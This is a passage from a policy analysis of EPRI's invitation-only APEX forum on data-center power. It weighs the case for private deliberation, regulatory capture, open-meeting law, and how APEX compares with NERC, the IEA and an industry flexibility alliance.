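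The case for common technical rules is strongest for equipment. The same companies sell backup power systems to data centers in many countries, and if requirements were similar, they could design and test each system once. A fault in Virginia affects voltage in other states, so a state that sets weak requirements puts its neighbors at risk. If rules differ, developers can choose to build where the requirements are weakest.

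Common rules on who may connect would bring less benefit. Singapore must ration scarce land and power, while Texas has plenty of land and a legislature that wants the investment. Requiring every American data center to match Ireland's renewable projects would add costs in regions that already have a lot of wind power, and might do little for regions with a crowded local grid. FERC made a similar argument when it chose separate orders, although this also gives developers more rules to learn.

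Local experiments can also keep a mistake from spreading. NERC more than doubled its size threshold between April and August 2026, which suggests that nobody yet knows the right number. Its working group can draw on Texas's ride-through standard only because ERCOT acted first. But NERC may have to set national limits before any data center built to that standard has experienced a real fault.

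## What can an invitation-only forum achieve?

EPRI can help regulators learn from one another before they write rules, though it can't give them legal powers they lack. It has chosen to do this through APEX in private, among guests it selects. Privacy may make the discussion more honest, but it also keeps out the households and businesses that pay for the grid.

### Why officials might learn more in private

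A state commissioner who approved a bad data center tariff has little reason to admit it in public, because the utility could quote the admission in its next case. In a closed meeting, the commissioner can tell a colleague from another state which clause failed. Officials can also discuss an idea, such as a lower size threshold, without prompting developers to file applications before it takes effect.

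The best evidence on whether privacy makes people franker comes from the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. Until 1993, most members didn't know that the Fed kept transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after the change, and looked for a stronger effect among newer members, whose reputations were less established.

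Once newer members knew the public would read their words, they brought more data to the discussion of the economy but joined in less when the committee debated what to do. By the researchers' measure, the topics they raised also came to have more influence on what others said later, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of candor.

APEX's members make no joint decisions, so candor may matter more there than at the Fed. Still, the study is a reason for EPRI to publish some record of the meetings, perhaps after a delay and without names.

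Sharing expertise is a simpler benefit. Few people understand how both a grid and a data center's power supplies react to a fault, and a small state commission may employ none of them. If 20 commissions each paid $300,000 for their own study, they would spend $6 million. One joint study for $1 million, plus $50,000 per commission to adapt it, would cost $2 million. But EPRI could save regulators even more by publishing the study. Privacy helps only with the parts that companies won't release, such as the protection settings at a particular site.

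Regulators could also use APEX to agree on evidence, such as definitions of a data center's size, before anyone proposes a common rule. Many could adopt these definitions under their existing powers.

Research on networks of officials gives this hope some support. In *Where Does Learning Take Place?* (2012), Füglister found that a Swiss canton was more likely to adopt another's successful health policy if both belonged to the same intergovernmental bodies. But cantons that work together may already have more in common. All cantons also operate under one federal constitution, while APEX's members come from countries with very different laws.

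Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) studied a network of European securities regulators that issued voluntary standards. They found that the size of a country's financial industry helped explain how fully the country adopted the standards. By analogy, a regulator with many data centers may act on what it hears at APEX, while one with few may do nothing until applications arrive. In that case, APEX would have little effect in the places where early advice could prevent the most trouble.

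### Who might be missing from the discussion

In September, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reported a poll in which 84% of Americans were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. In the same poll, 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans wanted developers to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need. EPRI's categories for APEX include non-governmental and public benefit organizations, which could cover a consumer advocate or a community group. Without a list of members, outsiders can't tell whether EPRI has invited one.

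Their absence would matter because regulators tend to hear far more from industry than from the public. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined 90 US rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. By the time the public could comment, the agency had made many of its choices.

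The number of contacts doesn't show how much they influenced the rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) came closer to measuring influence, covering more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses asked for, and did so more when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Other commenters had no such effect. Some businesses may have sent better evidence, but agencies could consider that evidence only because someone submitted it.

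Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Even without bribery, a regulator can drift toward an industry's view because the industry supplies most of the data and most of the people who understand it.

In electricity regulation, households seem to benefit from having a permanent opponent to the utilities. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that US state commissions allowed utilities lower returns where a public consumer advocate represented households. A lower return isn't always better for customers, since a utility that earns too little may neglect its network. But the finding suggests that regulators decide differently when someone argues for households.

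APEX's membership categories don't include technology companies or utilities, so it may be less exposed to capture than an ordinary industry conference. Capture is more likely to happen through research. If members rely mainly on EPRI's papers, they will mostly see the questions that EPRI and its funders chose to study.

A closed forum also has fewer people to catch mistakes. When EPRI Journal explained in 2026 why large customers wait so long for power, it cited a Berkeley Lab figure of 4.5 years in interconnection queues. That figure is for power plants and batteries, which go through a different process from data centers. The article is public, so any reader can spot the mistake. If a speaker made the same mistake at a private meeting, a dozen regulators could leave believing it.

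### Is EPRI independent?

The utilities that pay for much of EPRI's research also help govern it, though EPRI calls itself independent and no single company controls it. When EPRI launched OPAI in March 2025, the chair of EPRI's board came from PPL, a company that supplies electricity and gas in four states. Many regulators let utilities recover their payments to EPRI from customers, so households help fund it too.

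EPRI's members have a large stake in what APEX discusses. A regulated utility earns money by building for data centers, so it gains if regulators come to believe that growth lowers bills. Members disagree on some issues, such as who controls a data center's power supply, but most favor building.

Critics questioned the industry's research long before the AI boom. In *Currents of Death* (1989), the journalist Paul Brodeur accused the power industry, among others, of covering up health risks from electric and magnetic fields. EPRI was a major funder of research on those fields, so it had an obvious conflict of interest.

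At least one study that EPRI funded produced a finding that utilities can't have wanted. Savitz and Loomis (1995) followed nearly 139,000 workers at five utilities and found that deaths from brain cancer rose with exposure to magnetic fields, though deaths from leukemia did not. Later research has not established that the fields cause cancer. Still, EPRI had paid for a study that could have harmed its members, and the researchers published it.

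The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that often criticizes utilities, reported in *Utilities Knew* (2017) that EPRI was studying climate change by the 1970s. EPRI's members had access to sound research, but some later helped spread doubt about the science when it threatened their business.

EPRI's recent work is similarly mixed. Two of its researchers helped show that the amount of flexible load the grid can absorb is much smaller than enthusiasts had suggested, an unwelcome result for companies in DCFlex. Yet one EPRI presentation describes the effect of data centers on prices more favorably than EPRI's own research does. Regulators should take EPRI's modeling seriously but check its summaries against the full papers and against work that the industry did not fund.

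All of this concerns EPRI. Searches for APEX by name in early December 2026 found no published criticism or defense of the forum itself.

### What regulators may discuss in private

Regulators act partly as judges, so the law limits whom they can talk to about a case. In contested proceedings, FERC's rule on off-the-record communications prohibits private discussion of the merits between outsiders and commissioners or the staff who help decide the case. If such a discussion happens anyway, FERC must disclose it publicly.

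The rule allows broad policy discussion about an industry, as long as it takes place outside any particular case and doesn't address that case's merits. It also exempts rulemakings in which FERC invites public comment. A FERC commissioner could explain at an APEX meeting why the agency worries about sudden losses of load, but could not discuss whether PJM's pending plan for large customers is fair.

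Legal limits on discussing open cases seriously restrict APEX in its first year. FERC's June orders to the grid operators opened contested cases, and PJM's plan to buy emergency capacity was also before FERC. State commissions often take part in such cases, so a state official at an APEX meeting may represent one of the parties. The conversation members would find most useful may be one they can't legally have until the cases end.

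The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires a federal commission to announce a meeting and let the public watch if enough members to act for the agency deliberate together on its official business, unless one of ten exemptions applies. FERC has up to five commissioners and needs three for a quorum, so two can attend APEX together without triggering the law.

Even three commissioners might be able to attend. *FCC v. ITT World Communications*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1984, concerned meetings much like APEX's. Three members of the Federal Communications Commission, who formed a committee that could act for the commission on some matters, had met privately with European and Canadian officials to exchange information about telecommunications policy. The court ruled that the Government in the Sunshine Act did not cover these sessions, distinguishing informal background discussion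 from deliberation that leads to official decisions.

State laws can be much stricter. Florida's applies as soon as two members of the same commission discuss something likely to come before them. California's generally applies to a majority. Its exception for conferences covers only those open to the public, so three of the state's five utility commissioners couldn't rely on it if they discussed their work at APEX. Texas lets a quorum attend a workshop if it takes no formal action and discusses public business only incidentally. A single commissioner can attend under any of these laws, but many states also forbid private discussion of pending cases.

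Another federal law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires most committees that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings and open them to the public. The act covers groups that an agency sets up or manages, so it generally doesn't apply to a forum convened by a private organization like EPRI. It could apply to APEX if an agency began to direct the forum's work to get advice.

EPRI has published no safeguards against these legal risks. Its pre-launch description of APEX contains no rules on pending cases, quorums, conflicts of interest or records, though EPRI may have given members such rules privately. EPRI did attach an antitrust disclaimer to its open letter on Flex MOSAIC.

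Similar protection for APEX would take little effort. A lawyer could compare each agenda with the members' open cases and remove any item that overlaps. EPRI could also publish a summary of each meeting that lists who attended, what they discussed and which documents they received. Members could still speak freely if the summary didn't attribute remarks to anyone.

### How other bodies handle the same subject

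Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance on September 16, 2026 to promote flexible data centers. Harder counted 20 companies and organizations in the alliance, including the AI company Anthropic, the utility National Grid and the power producer Constellation. Emerald AI's chief executive put the number at 18 the same day (Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*).

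The alliance is openly a lobby. Heatmap's *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026) describes it as a trade group that grew out of an older one, founded in 2014 to represent companies that help customers cut their demand. Advanced Energy Management Alliance's *Co-located Load Proposal Comments* (2023) shows that Google already belonged to the older group in 2023, when the group presented its views on data centers beside power plants to a PJM committee.

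The alliance wants regulators to connect data centers sooner if they can reliably cut their demand. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists its principles, including common performance measures and clear duties for each data center before it connects. Sivaram told reporters that only "verifiable and enforceable" flexibility should count. Emerald AI would profit if regulators agreed, but the public might benefit too. Abraham Silverman, a former lawyer for New Jersey's utility regulator who has no role in the alliance, told Heatmap that effective flexibility could save consumers enormous sums.

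Outsiders can judge the alliance's arguments with its members' interests in mind. APEX seems more neutral because public bodies make up much of its intended membership, but outsiders can't see which organizations influence its discussions.

NERC's group on large loads works far more openly. NERC set it up as a task force in August 2024, a month after the first large loss of load in Virginia. The group announces its meeting dates, and NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists an email contact for joining. The group revised its first white paper after receiving more than 400 comments, then voted on it at an announced meeting, according to NERC's *Large Loads Task Force (LLTF) Technical Workshop and Meeting* (2025).

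In May 2026 the group published a guideline on reducing the risks from large loads. Henry's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes it as voluntary, near-term direction. A separate team drafted NERC's mandatory standards, and the first outline for that project drew 58 sets of industry comments (NERC, 2026). Observers can join the discussion at the drafting team's public meetings, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026).

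NERC filed standards with FERC 27 months after creating the task force, and those standards still include no ride-through limits. The voluntary guideline came out less than three months before the record loss of load in July 2026, which left little time to change settings at dozens of sites. NERC's open process was slow, but engineers elsewhere can read the drafts and learn from them.

Openness also doesn't keep industry from influencing the result. Reading 400 comments or joining a drafting team takes time, and NERC asked members of one expert advisory group for at least three hours a week. A large technology company can spare an engineer for this work much more easily than a neighborhood association can. But NERC's public record lets others see what the companies asked for.

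The IEA's reach is closer to what EPRI wants for APEX. Its members are national governments, whose representatives meet in private, but the agency publishes its estimates and methods, so anyone can compare its forecasts with what happens. It has asked data center operators to disclose more, but it can't require them to.

| Body | Who takes part | What outsiders can see | Results by early December 2026 |
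|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | Senior people whom EPRI invites | A description of the forum and EPRI's own research | None published |
| AI Energy Management Alliance | About 20 AI and energy companies and organizations | Leading members and policy principles | A common lobbying position |
| NERC's large-load group | Industry specialists and others who ask to join | Meeting dates, white papers and the guideline | White papers and a voluntary guideline |
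| IEA | National governments and the agency's staff | Data, projections and methods | Regular global estimates |

The Western Interconnection Regional Advisory Body, which brings together states and provinces in western North America, comes closest to involving regulators in open work on common rules. In 2026 it set out to advise NERC and others on common connection and performance requirements for large loads, and it asked an industry group to discuss a template (WIRAB (2026)). Its members share a grid, so each has a practical reason to care what the others require.

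APEX could still add something that none of these bodies offers by bringing together a lender, a state commissioner and a foreign regulator, who rarely discuss the same data center contract. The NERC group concentrates on engineering in North America, the alliance argues for its members, and the IEA writes mostly for governments. At APEX, lenders and regulators may notice problems that each would miss alone, such as a lender counting on 20 years of revenue from a contract that a regulator allows to end after 15.

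### Has EPRI's convening led to adoption?

EPRI is good at getting organizations to join its projects. DCFlex grew from 14 members to 45 in about a year, according to Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility*. The open letter supporting Flex MOSAIC began with more than 30 signatories, EPRI reported, and later passed 50.

The non-binding letter asks utilities to engage with the framework and asks regulators to create ways of recognizing flexibility, but sets no deadline for either. Ann Rendahl, president of the national association of state utility regulators, responded with similar caution. Rendahl looked forward to "engaging with EPRI and others" and wanted any benefits to come without shifting costs to customers.

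Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating guidelines three months after the launch. In September the AI Energy Management Alliance called for standard performance measures, including response speed and duration. Flex MOSAIC, in which Google and NVIDIA took part, already classifies both, but Parker's announcement of the alliance doesn't mention it.

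A better test of adoption is whether utilities, regulators or grid operators reward customers for meeting a Flex MOSAIC class, for example with an earlier connection or a lower charge. New tariffs for large customers offer many chances to do so. State regulators approved 29 in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, according to EPRI Journal. A limited search in late 2026 found no tariff or rule that uses the classes, but confirming this would require reading the tariffs state by state.

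It is also too soon to call Flex MOSAIC a failure. It was eight months old in late November, and EPRI had planned to release the tools for using it by the end of the year. Regulators often take many months to decide a tariff case. If no new tariff uses the classes by the end of 2027, lack of time will be a much weaker explanation.

APEX could improve the odds, because EPRI is inviting the regulators who approve tariffs and the lenders who read the contracts. But it starts at a disadvantage to DCFlex, which gave its participants a defined job. Companies can send up to two representatives to each of DCFlex's technical groups, which meet two or three times a year, and a utility can test the resulting classes on a real application. EPRI has not announced a comparable product for APEX's members to use.
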